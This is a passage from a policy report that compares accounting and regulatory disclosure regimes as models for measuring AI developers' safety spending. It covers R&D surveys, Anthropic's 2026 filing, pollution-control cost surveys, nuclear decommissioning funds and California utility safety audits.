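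A primary-purpose rule is also all-or-nothing, like the SEC's test for storm repairs, so a small change in judgment can move the whole cost of a programme from one category to another. This is tolerable in national statistics because errors on thousands of programmes partly cancel out, but they might not for a company with five big programmes and a reason to prefer one classification.

### The US business survey

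The US government measures companies' research and development (R&D) through the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Science Foundation's statistics centre. Companies in the sample are legally required to answer, and the government publishes only totals that do not reveal any one company's figures. According to the survey, businesses performed $692 billion of R&D in the United States in 2022, nearly four-fifths of it development.

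The survey's definition of R&D follows the Frascati Manual, but its questions start from the company's accounts. Companies report their worldwide R&D expense, which for a public company should match the figure it gave the SEC, and then the adjustments needed to calculate the R&D performed in the United States. Those adjustments explain most of the difference between the accounting and survey figures.

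For example, a company might report $1 billion of R&D in its accounts. That total includes $250 million spent by its laboratory in London and $50 million paid to outside research firms. The company also did $80 million of research under a contract with the Pentagon, which its accounts show as a cost of serving a customer, not as R&D. It therefore performed $780 million of research in the United States, although the $1 billion in its accounts is also correct.

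The Frascati Manual and company accounts also treat research equipment differently. The manual counts the full price in the year of purchase and ignores depreciation, while company accounts usually count each year's depreciation instead. The American survey collects figures for both. The choice of method would matter a great deal for a developer that bought $4 billion of chips in one year and none in the next.

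Since 2008, versions of the survey have also asked companies to estimate how much of their R&D had applications in energy or environmental protection. Recent versions ask about AI as a technology, but no category separates AI safety research from other AI research. The environmental question is still a useful precedent because it shows that companies can estimate the share of their research that serves a public purpose, at least when their answers are confidential and nobody ranks them by the results. Accountants do not audit these estimates, and a company loses nothing by giving a rough one, but both would change if investors and journalists could read them.

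### Anthropic's 2026 registration statement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to 凤凰网's *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026), a Chinese report that valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

The trade magazine *Research & Development World* put Anthropic's R&D for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, in a chart that appears beside Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). The chart placed Anthropic above seven large drug companies, including Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives no R&D figure, but it reports from the filing that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, which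 puts operating costs at $16.979 billion. R&D of $9.74 billion would be 57% of that, which is high for a software company but believable for one that spends heavily on training new models. This supports the magazine's figure but doesn't confirm it.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, and its R&D expense was $9.74 billion. Together they come to $18.685 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than the company's total operating costs, so the two figures must overlap. If the R&D figure is right, it includes at least $1.7 billion of computing, and probably a good deal more, since Anthropic also had to pay for sales staff, lawyers and everything else. The R&D figure can't include all $8.945 billion, because Anthropic also needs computing to run its models for customers.

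Splitting the cost of chips between research and customers is a joint-cost problem, like that of the chemical factory's furnace. The same chip can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Under ASC 730, the cost of training belongs in R&D, and the cost of answering customers is a cost of revenue. A developer with good logs can split the bill according to hours of use, but it still needs a convention for idle chips and for customer conversations that it later uses to improve the model.

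Share awards also complicate the figure. Companies normally record them in the same line as the employee's salary, so R&D expense can change without any change in research. Facebook reported $705 million of R&D in the quarter of its 2012 listing and $244 million in the next quarter. The first figure included a large one-off charge, triggered by the listing, for shares that employees had earned over several years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's costs for that quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. If the company assigned part of this to its researchers' departments, that part would appear as R&D although it paid for no research. A safety figure built from the same payroll data would show the same jumps.

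The total also includes research on subjects other than AI models. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory and bought a small drug developer. It has not disclosed separate revenue or spending for its life-science work, according to *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026), a report on AI companies' move into medicine. If that work grows, Anthropic's R&D total will grow with it, and the share that goes to AI safety will fall even if the company makes no cuts to safety spending.

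Neither Nolan nor EconoTimes reports any safety figure from the accounts, and ASC 730 does not require one. The cover of the registration statement mentions a "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that purpose. The report must contain some factual information, but the board chooses the standards for measuring progress, and these need not include spending.

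Anthropic might not want to emphasise a large safety budget in a filing written for investors. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), based on a close reading of the filing, that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to look more like a normal business. This is one commentator's reading, but if he is right, a developer might prefer a narrow definition of safety spending when reporting to shareholders and a broad one when reporting to regulators. It would then matter a lot which of them a rule required it to report to.

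A rule about capital expenditure, like Item 101, would have missed nearly all of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, because the company mostly rented its computing. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts its capital spending for that period at $482 million, equal to less than 3% of its operating costs. Tully also reports that the company now plans to buy chips for some data centres that other firms operate. If it does, the cost of the same safety experiment could move from a rental bill to the depreciation of an asset, and a capital spending rule would begin to capture it. The company's compute and infrastructure costs are also growing quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts them at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

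Other developers' R&D totals do not show how much they spent on safety. Alphabet's $49.3 billion for 2024 includes work on phones and self-driving cars, and Meta's $43.9 billion includes work on virtual-reality headsets. Alphabet also groups some shared AI research, including the cost of developing its general models, with other central costs outside its main business segments. OpenAI was still a private company when Reuters, citing The Information, reported that it had spent $6.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2025.

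### Three kinds of safety work under the Frascati criteria

Suppose an AI developer spends $300 million a year on interpretability research, pre-release testing, and content filtering, all of which it calls safety work.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, such as which internal signals come before a lie. Their work easily meets all five criteria. They form new hypotheses, can't know whether these will hold, and record methods that others can repeat. Most of the work is applied research, because the developer wants to detect or prevent bad behaviour, but some has no definite use and counts as basic research.

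Testing before release is harder to classify. A team that invents a way to find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is doing R&D. Running the same 5,000 questions on each new model to check that the score is below a limit looks like the routine testing that the Manual excludes. A developer could reply that drug trials also follow standard procedures, and the Manual counts them. That comparison is fair if the results can send the model back for more training or teach the developer something new, but it is weaker if the design is settled and the test only completes a checklist before launch. ASC 730 probably counts more of this testing as R&D, since it includes the testing of prototypes before production.

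Content filtering blocks dangerous requests and answers while customers use the model. Running a filter is part of operating the service, so it fails the tests of novelty and uncertainty however much harm it prevents. Only designing a new kind of filter would count as research and development. In the company's accounts, the cost of running the filter would probably appear as a cost of revenue, along with the other computing costs of serving customers.

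| Work | Hypothetical cost | R&D under Frascati? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | $100 million | Yes |
| Designing new tests | $20 million | Yes |
| Running established tests before release | $40 million | Usually not |
| Designing a new kind of filter | $15 million | Yes |
| Running filters on customers' requests | $125 million | No |

On this reading, the developer has $135 million of safety R&D, less than half of its $300 million safety spending. Counting the established tests would raise the figure to $175 million. If the developer's total R&D is $1.5 billion, safety R&D makes up 9% of it, or nearly 12% with the established tests included. It would be a mistake for the developer to divide the full $300 million by $1.5 billion and announce 20%, because the $300 million includes the filters' running costs and the $1.5 billion does not.

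If an AI developer had to report only its safety R&D, it could cut the filters that protect the public today, hire more interpretability researchers and report higher safety spending. A rule would also have to require a second figure for running costs, with safety separated from ordinary operations. The Census Bureau tried to make that separation for pollution control by asking factories directly. For research, a regulator could start from the audited R&D total that public developers already publish and ask what share of researchers' time and computing went to safety.

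## The US survey that separated pollution control from production spending

The Census Bureau used the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey to ask US factories how much they spent on controlling pollution. It ran the survey for every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and after that only for 1999 and 2005. The survey covered both operating costs and capital expenditure, and the bureau gave plants a method for dividing joint costs between pollution control and production.

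For 2005 the bureau sampled about 20,000 of the country's more than 350,000 manufacturing plants. It left out clothing factories, which spend very little on pollution control, and plants with fewer than 20 employees. *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2007) estimates that these small plants accounted for only 3% of manufacturers' environmental spending in 1999. Each plant reported its own spending. Head-office costs counted only if head office billed them to the plant, and research and development didn't count.

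Plants were legally required to answer, and the bureau expected the form to take about eight hours. In its *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), the bureau promised that only people sworn to confidentiality would see a plant's answers, and only for statistical use. Even the copy in the plant's own files was immune from legal process, so neighbours who sued over pollution couldn't demand it. Approved researchers can study individual answers at secure sites, but everyone else sees only totals for industries and states.

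US manufacturers spent $5.9 billion on pollution control equipment in 2005 and had $20.7 billion of pollution control operating costs, according to EPA's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*. The operating costs were less than 1% of the value of their output. Excluding $2.8 billion of depreciation, plants spent three times as much on running pollution controls as on buying new ones. A disclosure rule limited to capital expenditure, like the SEC's Item 101, would have missed most of this spending.

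### Equipment that only controls pollution

The easiest spending to count is on equipment that treats pollution at the end of a production process, such as the chemical factory's scrubber. Ross, Gallaher and colleagues explain in *PACE Survey* (2004) that much of this equipment is separate from the rest of the plant, so its purpose is clear. But a plant's accounts may not show what the equipment costs to run.

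The bureau's guidelines include the example of a plant that spends $8 million on an exhaust system for a dryer. Of this, $1.8 million pays for a device that separates the dried product from the air, which the plant would need even without environmental rules. The plant reports only the other $6.2 million, which it spent on a chimney and a second device that removes the remaining dust, both to meet air pollution standards.

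The same reasoning applies to running costs. If a plant buys 1,000 tons of low-sulphur coal at $30 a ton when ordinary coal costs $20, it reports only the extra $10,000. The comparison is simple because both kinds of coal have a market price.

### Two furnaces

The cost of preventing pollution inside the production process is harder to measure. Plants had to report only the *incremental cost*, which is the difference between what they spent and what they would have spent without the environmental purpose. The bureau also required that pollution control be the primary purpose of the spending. Plants were to leave out any project that would have raised profits anyway, even if it also reduced pollution, but they could still report any part they could specifically identify as pollution control, such as a gas detector.

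The chemical factory's $30 million furnace has the same output as an ordinary $24 million one. If its better seals only stop gas from escaping, the factory reports the $6 million difference as capital expenditure in the first year. Assuming either furnace would last ten years, the factory also reports $600,000 of depreciation a year as an operating cost.

Suppose the seals also save $500,000 of fuel a year. Over ten years they save $5 million, ignoring interest, which is less than the extra $6 million. The factory would not have paid extra for the fuel savings alone, so it still reports $6 million and lists the savings separately as a "cost offset". Anyone who reads only the headline figure will think the cleaner furnace cost $6 million, when the net cost was about $1 million.

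If the seals save $700,000 a year instead, they pay for themselves. The factory would have bought the better furnace even without considering pollution, so it reports zero. An extra $200,000 a year in expected fuel savings has cut its reported spending by $6 million, although it bought the same furnace and emits the same amount of gas.

The answer also depends on how quickly the company requires investments to pay for themselves. If the limit is five years, fuel savings of $700,000 a year add up to only $3.5 million. Without the environmental purpose, the company would have chosen the ordinary furnace, so the $6 million counts again. Two companies with different payback limits could therefore correctly report different amounts for the same furnace and the same expected savings.

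The method also needs a price for the furnace that the factory didn't buy. That is easy to find while manufacturers sell both models. After twenty years of air pollution rules, they may sell only the better-sealed one, and the factory would have to guess what a leakier furnace would cost. The factory might well report zero pollution control spending because the cleaner furnace has become standard, even if pollution rules are the reason.

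Real plants had these difficulties too. *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey* (Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian, 2008) describes a manufacturer that had bought more accurate spray guns. The guns used less coating, which saved money and reduced fumes. The person who filled in the form didn't know whether the company had bought them to save money or to reduce fumes. Head office usually made investment decisions, so the plant's environmental manager often had to guess the motive.

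Some equipment also protected workers, and the bureau did not count worker protection as pollution control. At small plants, a single fan might pull dust away from workers and push it through a filter before it reached the outside air. Some of these plants reported all of the fan's electricity, and others reported none.

### How the questions changed

Until 1994, the survey counted preventing, treating, recycling and disposing of pollution as pollution abatement. For 1999, the bureau narrowed the term to treatment and handled the other activities separately. It also removed depreciation and permit costs from operating costs, and added clothing factories, small plants, mines and power stations to the survey. Becker and Shadbegian (2004), in *A Change of PACE*, warn that items with the same name in 1994 and 1999 often measured different things.

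Ross and colleagues calculated that manufacturers' reported spending averaged about $27 billion a year from 1990 to 1994. In 1999 it was about $15 billion. Becker and Shadbegian adjusted for the changes as well as they could and still found a 27% fall between 1994 and 1999. They suspected that part of this fall was also artificial, because the 1999 instructions were less explicit and the bureau did less to correct or fill in poor answers.

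EPA then paid for a thorough redesign, which brought back the broad definition and kept separate figures for the four activities because researchers wanted them. Plants had previously been asked to report each type of cost separately for air, water and solid waste, which did not match how they kept their records. They now gave a total for each type of cost and estimated what percentage of the overall total went to air, water and solid waste.

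In 2005 the bureau tested a draft on 2,051 plants, most of them in heavily polluting industries. Nearly 13% of those that answered the question about operating costs reported none. Becker and Shadbegian found this hard to believe. Some of the forms had gone to power companies' offices instead of their power stations, but the two concluded that some other plants were not telling the truth.

They also compared answers from 444 plants with the same plants' answers from 1994. After adjusting for inflation, reported operating costs other than depreciation had fallen by an average of 21%. Spending fell 49% on water pollution and 46% on outside contractors, but rose 14% on air pollution. Plants may really have cut some of these costs, but the draft was also vaguer than the 1994 form about what to include. The final version therefore listed which costs to include and exclude, and gave many more worked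 examples.

The redesign also dealt with costs that plants wanted to report but that were outside the survey's scope. One refinery had spent over $100 million to make cleaner fuel, which reduces pollution from cars, not from the refinery. The bureau gave refineries a separate box for this spending and left the answers out of its published tables. Without the box, refineries might have reported the money as pollution control at the plant.

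EPA considers the 2005 survey similar enough to the 1994 one to compare them. In 2005 dollars, capital expenditure fell from $10.0 billion to $5.9 billion and operating costs from $24.7 billion to $20.7 billion. The comparison is inexact. For example, labour costs in 2005 included employee benefits for the first time, so the actual fall in operating costs was probably somewhat larger.

### Checking plants' answers against engineers' estimates

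As part of the redesign, the research institute RTI International sent an engineer and an economist to 18 plants that had volunteered to fill in a draft form. The visitors looked at the pollution controls, asked how staff had worked out their answers, and made their own estimates from equipment prices, wages and energy use. Gallaher and colleagues say nobody had done this before in the survey's history.

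The plants' reported capital expenditure was close to RTI's own estimates. For the spending RTI could check, the plants reported $157 million and RTI estimated $161 million. The two figures were within 30% of each other at every plant where RTI could compare them.

Operating costs were much less reliable. RTI could check only about half of them, and for that half the plants reported $46 million, while RTI estimated $61 million. Two power stations caused the whole shortfall. They left out about $26 million of electricity for their pollution controls because they generated it themselves and didn't meter it. The remaining plants reported 34% more than RTI estimated. RTI had expected its estimates to be low because standard cost manuals don't allow for oversized equipment or awkward sites, so the higher figure does not prove that the plants exaggerated.

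Individual plants' answers differed from RTI's estimates far more than the totals did. A petroleum plant reported 19% of RTI's estimate for the operating costs it could check, and a pulp mill reported 295%. Only eight of the 18 plants came within 30% of RTI's estimate. Gallaher and colleagues conclude that the errors largely cancel out in the totals but matter for research on individual plants. Errors of this size would also matter a great deal under a rule requiring publication of each company's figure.

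The test provides little evidence about joint costs. Almost all the capital expenditure that RTI checked was for treatment equipment. The plants reported $3 million of capital spending on preventing pollution, but RTI could check only $151,000 of it. In the full 2005 survey, prevention made up more than a third of capital expenditure. The engineers confirmed that plants can report the cost of a scrubber, but they hardly tested the plants' answers about furnaces.

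Some of the plants' answers were also little more than guesses. When the draft form asked what share of spending dealt with hazardous pollutants, many plants wrote a round number such as 0%, 50% or 100%. Some chose 100% because they assumed that any project EPA required must involve hazardous pollution. The bureau dropped the question. Other plants classified dust filters as prevention because filters prevent dust from reaching the air, so the bureau renamed the treatment category "treatment/capture".

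### Whether reported spending matches the true burden

Economists have also tested the survey by estimating how much a plant's total costs rise when its reported environmental costs rise by $1. The increase should be about $1 if the reported figure captures the full cost of pollution control. It will be higher if pollution control also slows production or takes up managers' time, because those costs appear elsewhere in the accounts, and lower if pollution control also saves fuel or materials.

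Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, studied 55 steel mills from 1979 to 1988. An extra $1 of visible environmental cost was associated with a $10 to $11 increase in total costs. By this estimate, each extra $1 of visible environmental cost came with $9 to $10 of hidden environmental costs.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, concluded the opposite, that reported costs may overstate the burden. A 1998 version of their paper covered plants in eleven industries. In their preferred model, an extra $1 of reported spending raised total costs by only 13 cents. But the estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could easily have been $1, so the study is much better evidence against a figure of $10 than against the survey's accuracy.

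One reason for the conflict is that researchers can compare plants with each other or with themselves over time. Gray and Shadbegian (1995) did both in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity*. Across plants, each additional $1 of pollution control cost was associated with a productivity loss of $1.74 at paper mills, $1.35 at oil refineries and $3.28 at steel mills. When they followed each plant over time, the relationship was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

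An old steel mill may have high pollution costs and high production costs simply because it is old, so comparing different mills can make pollution control look more expensive than it is. Morgenstern and colleagues avoided that problem in their preferred model by following the same mill over time. But much of the change in a mill's answers from one year to the next may be reporting error, such as when a new environmental manager forgets the electricity bill. Random errors like this push the estimate towards zero.

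The other reason is the joint cost problem. If plants leave out a cleaner process because its main purpose was to raise profits, the survey may miss some real environmental costs. If they include the full extra cost of a furnace that also saves fuel, the reported total is too high. Gallaher and colleagues consider this difficulty with pollution prevention a main cause of the conflicting results.

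This is consistent with the engineers' findings, because a plant can report exactly what it spent on a scrubber even if the scrubber slows production and costs it twice as much in lost sales. The survey measured total spending on identifiable equipment reasonably well, but I would not use it, or any of these multipliers, to estimate the full cost of environmental rules to a particular plant.

### Why the survey stopped

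The Census Bureau ended the annual survey after 1994 to save money. The government's wider estimate of national spending on pollution control ended at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997), that estimate put the 1994 total at $122 billion, of which businesses paid $65 billion.

EPA paid for the 1999 and 2005 surveys because it needed the figures to estimate what its rules cost. The White House budget office doubted that plants could give meaningful answers and approved the 1999 survey for one year only. After seeing the results of the redesign, it approved surveys for 2005, 2006 and 2007, but EPA and the bureau ran only the first. EPA blamed limited resources and said no new survey would start before 2009. The 2005 survey appears to have been the last, so the improved form produced only one year of data.

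The furnace method could also apply to training that makes an AI model both safer and more useful. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on teaching a model to answer ordinary questions well and refuse dangerous ones. If it would have spent $70 million on usefulness alone, the incremental cost of safety is $30 million. But customers also avoid models that give dangerous advice, so the developer might have spent $90 million to win their business, which would make the incremental cost $10 million. If it would have done all the training for commercial reasons, the incremental cost is zero. A regulator would have to decide which alternative to use for comparison, and no supplier could quote a price for it as one could for an ordinary furnace.

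## Nuclear decommissioning funds reported to the regulator

Owners of US nuclear reactors must report how much money they have saved for dismantling each reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, compares that amount with a minimum set by a formula, and an owner with too little has to make up the difference. The Census Bureau had no comparable figure for what factories should have spent when it asked them about their pollution control spending.

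Decommissioning a reactor means taking it out of service and removing enough radioactivity for the NRC to end its licence. The work usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor, and most of that is spent after the plant has stopped earning money. *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (Kock, 2026) traces the funding requirement to 1988. The NRC began requiring regular reports ten years later because it expected governments to deregulate electricity generation. An owner that sells power in a competitive market can't rely on a state regulator to let it charge customers for the cleanup.

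### What owners report

The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.75, sets out the duty in NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. Owners report by 31 March at least every two years, or every year if a reactor is within five years of closing, has closed early or is part of a merger. For each reactor, the report must give:

- the minimum amount required;
- the fund's balance at the end of the previous year;
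- the amounts the owner still has to collect, year by year;
- the owner's assumptions about rising costs and investment returns;
- any customer contracts the owner relies on, and any changes to the trust or to the way it secures the money.

Kock explains that an owner must correct any shortfall by the time its next report is due, although the list doesn't include a plan for doing so. The owner can pay more into the fund or provide a guarantee from its parent company, and investment growth may also close the gap.

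Reactor owners generally build up the money in a trust outside their control. While the reactor runs, the trustee can normally pay only for decommissioning and the fund's own expenses, and must give the NRC 30 working days' notice of most payments. This arrangement makes the balance much easier to verify than a factory's spending on cleaner furnaces, because the trustee's records show how much is there and nobody has to divide it between safety and production.

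The schedule of future payments matters most for new reactors. The fund for Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which started commercial operation in 2023, held $38.6 million at the end of 2024, against a minimum of $549.4 million. Its projected balance at shutdown in 2062 is $995.8 million, according to NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. At 2% annual growth, the existing money would reach only about $81 million by then, so nearly all of the projected balance depends on future payments or other guarantees.

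### How the formula works

The minimum depends on the type of reactor and its thermal power, *P*, the heat it produces in megawatts. A boiling water reactor is more expensive to dismantle than a pressurised water reactor because it sends steam from the fuel through the turbine, which contaminates more equipment. A pressurised water reactor keeps the water that touches its fuel away from the turbine.

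| Reactor type | 1,200 to 3,400 megawatts | 3,400 megawatts or more |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | $(75 + 0.0088*P*) million | $105 million |
| Boiling water | $(104 + 0.009*P*) million | $135 million |

Smaller reactors count as 1,200 megawatts. These amounts are in January 1986 dollars, and the owner updates them each year by multiplying by at least:

0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*

*L*, *E* and *B* are the current costs of labour, energy and waste burial divided by their January 1986 costs. The weights are each category's approximate share of the 1986 cost of dismantling two reference reactors. *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (Short and Toyooka, 2025) calculates *B* from prices at four disposal sites.

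Braidwood 1 in Illinois is a pressurised water reactor above 3,400 megawatts, so its base amount is $105 million. For a reactor of this type in the Midwest, Short and Toyooka give factors of 3.34 for labour, 3.373 for energy and 12.405 for burial:

0.65 × 3.34 + 0.13 × 3.373 + 0.22 × 12.405 = 5.339

$105 million × 5.339 = $561 million

The NRC lists $558.8 million, probably because it used labour and energy prices from a different month. Burial made up 22% of the cost in 1986 but makes up 51% of the current minimum, because its price has risen much faster than wages. The minimum is therefore sensitive to what a few disposal companies charge. Lower prices at a site in Utah helped reduce Braidwood's burial factor from 13.711 in 2022 to 12.405 in 2024, which lowered the minimum by about $30 million.

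The owner's choice of disposal site can change the amount needed even more. A similar reactor in South Carolina would need about $1.17 billion if it sent all its waste to the site in that state, but about $560 million if it sent most of it to Utah. The NRC lets owners choose the option that best fits their situation, so even a fixed formula leaves room for judgment. The cheaper option is realistic because the Utah site accepts most of this waste.

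### Checking Braidwood's fund

Braidwood 1's fund held $497.6 million at the end of 2024, $61 million less than the minimum. The fund still met the rule because the owner can count future investment returns of up to 2% a year above inflation, or more if the authority that sets its electricity rates allows it. The NRC expects the reactor to close in October 2046. At 2% for 21.8 years, the fund would grow to about $766 million in 2024 dollars, close to the NRC's projection of $769.7 million and well above the minimum.

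At that rate of return, the fund needed only about $363 million at the end of 2024 to reach the minimum by 2046, so it could have lost 27% of its value and still passed. The 20-year licence extension also closed a shortfall without any new contributions. Without the extension, Braidwood 1 would have had to close in October 2026 with about $516 million, $43 million less than the minimum, not counting any earnings during dismantling.

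The comparison assumes that decommissioning costs will rise no faster than inflation. Since 1986 the minimum has risen more than fivefold, while US consumer prices have roughly tripled. If that difference continued, Braidwood's minimum would reach about $790 million in 2024 dollars by 2046, slightly more than the fund. But the burial factor for reactors like Braidwood has fallen slightly since 2018, and the NRC would see a growing gap in the biennial reports long before the reactor closed.

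### Shortfalls after 2008 and the funds today

The reports soon showed the funds' losses from the 2008 stock market crash. In June 2009 NRC staff contacted the owners of 18 plants whose latest reports suggested they would have too little money for decommissioning. The owners could pay in more, provide guarantees or, if the NRC had extended a reactor's licence, count the fund's expected growth over the extra years. The market recovery then probably closed much of the shortfall.

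The latest reports show no shortfalls at any of the 94 operating reactors, according to Kock. Their funds held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, while the NRC put the total at roughly $67 billion at the end of 2022. The investment consultant Callan found that funds grew from 82.5% of owners' total cost estimates to almost 100% over those two years, largely because share prices rose. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1999) had put the cost of decommissioning all US commercial plants at about $30 billion, of which $14 billion was unfunded.

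Owners have accumulated a lot of money since the reports began, but disclosure alone doesn't explain this. The law requires them to secure the money as well as report it, and many can collect it from electricity customers. A balance can also rise without the owner contributing more, since gains in a good year for shares can exceed the owner's contributions.

Once dismantling begins, owners report every year on what they have spent, what remains in the fund and how much the rest of the work will cost. They must also explain differences between estimated and actual costs, which companies don't have to do for their environmental spending projections under Item 101. If the money in the fund and permitted returns don't cover the remaining cost, the report must include extra financial assurance. At Fermi 1 in Michigan, for example, the fund was about $24.4 million short, and the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning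 Funding Status Report Table 2* records a $35 million guarantee from the owner, DTE Energy, to cover the shortfall.

### GAO's criticism of the formula

A fund can meet the minimum and still be too small if the formula underestimates the cost. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) raised this concern after comparing the formula with owners' estimates for their own sites. In some cases the formula covered as little as 57% of the cost, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2014). If it covered only 57% for Braidwood 1, dismantling the reactor would cost about $980 million, and its projected fund would be about $210 million short.

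One reason to doubt the formula is that it is based on engineering studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers updated the cost studies between 1993 and 1996, but the NRC did not use the results to change the formula, according to a later reassessment done for the agency. The formula also leaves out the costs of spent fuel, clean buildings that don't need to be removed to end the licence, and waste from normal operations stored on site.

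Power Magazine reported that GAO also found the NRC had not checked whether owners followed its investment rules. These rules limit investments in nuclear companies, whose shares could collapse after an accident just as reactors had to close early.

The NRC disagreed with GAO's recommendation on the formula, and its chairman answered questions about this from Representative Edward Markey (Macfarlane, 2012). The agency says the formula ensures that owners have the bulk of the money and was never meant to predict the actual cost. Owners must also submit a preliminary cost estimate about five years before a reactor closes, which gives them limited time to respond. Braidwood's owner would have to find $42 million a year to close a $210 million gap in five years.

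Recent figures support GAO's view that the formula estimates costs poorly. Diablo Canyon 1 in California has a site-specific estimate of $1.38 billion, while the formula gives a minimum of about $570 million for a large pressurised water reactor in the West. Its fund held $1.92 billion, however, enough to cover the higher figure. Nationally, about a third of operating reactors have projected balances at least twice the amount the NRC lists for them, and the formula matters most for reactors with smaller surpluses.

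The decommissioning fund for Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania is projected to hold $414.9 million at shutdown, 45% of the site-specific cost estimate of $921 million. The NRC still found no shortfall, because owners can take up to 60 years to finish decommissioning and the NRC counts investment returns during that time. At 2% a year, the fund would take about 40 years to reach $921 million, even if the owner spent nothing from it. The plan may be financially sound, but people could live near a closed reactor for decades while its fund grows.

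### Changes proposed in 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed letting certain new reactors use a cost estimate for their own design instead of the formula. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency thinks the formula, which it developed for large reactors, could make owners of small ones set aside too much money. Because the formula treats every small reactor as if it produced 1,200 megawatts of heat, the owner of a 200-megawatt pressurised water reactor in the Midwest would need about $457 million, four-fifths of the amount for Braidwood 1. The NRC would have to approve each estimate, and the owner would update it every year and replace it with a site-specific one as shutdown approached.

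The same proposal would allow licence renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20. At 2% a year, money more than doubles in 40 years, so a longer renewal could make a small fund look sufficient. The comment period closed on 31 August. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the NRC expected to issue the final rule in December. The NRC appears not to have issued it by early December.

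From 2027, NRC staff will also report the results to the commissioners in a shorter note that highlights owners with deficiencies, but they will still publish a table of every reactor's fund.

These reports are useful because the NRC compares each fund's balance with a required minimum, the calculated liability. A balance of $497.6 million would mean little on its own. If a fund falls short, the owner must act. California's utility regulator also has a benchmark for safety spending, but that benchmark is an authorised budget rather than an estimate of future costs.

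There is no agreed formula for how much an AI developer should set aside for safety. Engineers could list a reactor's contaminated parts and price their removal, but nobody has a comparable list of the work needed to make a frontier model safe. The one-third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues propose is a target, not an estimate of what that work would cost. If a developer reported $400 million, a regulator could check that the money existed but would have no benchmark for whether it was enough.

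## California utilities' reports of authorised and actual safety spending

California's large energy utilities must report each year how much the state authorised for each of their safety programmes and how much they spent. Of the nine regimes, this one comes closest to direct disclosure of safety spending. Such reporting is possible because the utilities are regulated monopolies. Every three or four years, each utility files a general rate case with the California Public Utilities Commission, setting out its planned work and the likely cost. Consumer groups and others contest the plans, and the Commission decides how much the utility may collect from its customers.

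The utility doesn't have to follow the resulting budget line by line. Because it plans about two years ahead, the Commission lets it move money between programmes if the change is reasonable. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) explains how underspending affects profit. If the Commission authorises $50 million for leak repairs and the utility spends $40 million, shareholders generally keep the other $10 million. Underspending on capital also raises profit at first, but lowers it later, because a utility earns a return on what it has invested.

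### The San Bruno audit

On 9 September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In 2007 PG&E had won approval to spend $5 million of its customers' money replacing a high-risk section of the pipeline north of the blast site. It never did the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs’ pay instead, PUC president says* (2015).

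The Commission's safety staff had Overland Consulting, a utility auditing firm, compare what PG&E could have spent on gas transmission and storage with what it did spend. The audit, finished in December 2011, found that since 1997 PG&E had underspent by $39 million on operations and maintenance and $95 million on capital. An expert hired by PG&E disputed the figures. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012), Overland accepted some of the expert's corrections, which made the capital shortfall larger.

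| 1997 to 2010 | Authorised (Overland) | Actual (Overland) | Difference (Overland) | Difference (PG&E's expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | $1,021 million | $981 million | −$40 million | +$19 million |
| Capital | $1,733 million | $1,616 million | −$117 million | +$262 million |

The dispute over capital spending was mostly about how much the Commission had authorised. PG&E's expert said the company had spent $275 million, or 82%, more than authorised in 2008 to 2010, which implies an authorised total of about $335 million. Overland put that total at $662 million. Both sets of figures imply that PG&E spent about $610 million. For some earlier years, Overland had to infer the authorised amount from the papers behind a rate settlement. On operating costs, the expert calculated a $19 million overspend, but he had included $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the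 explosion. Excluding that money leaves a $3 million underspend. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary by the expert's firm, still states that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts.

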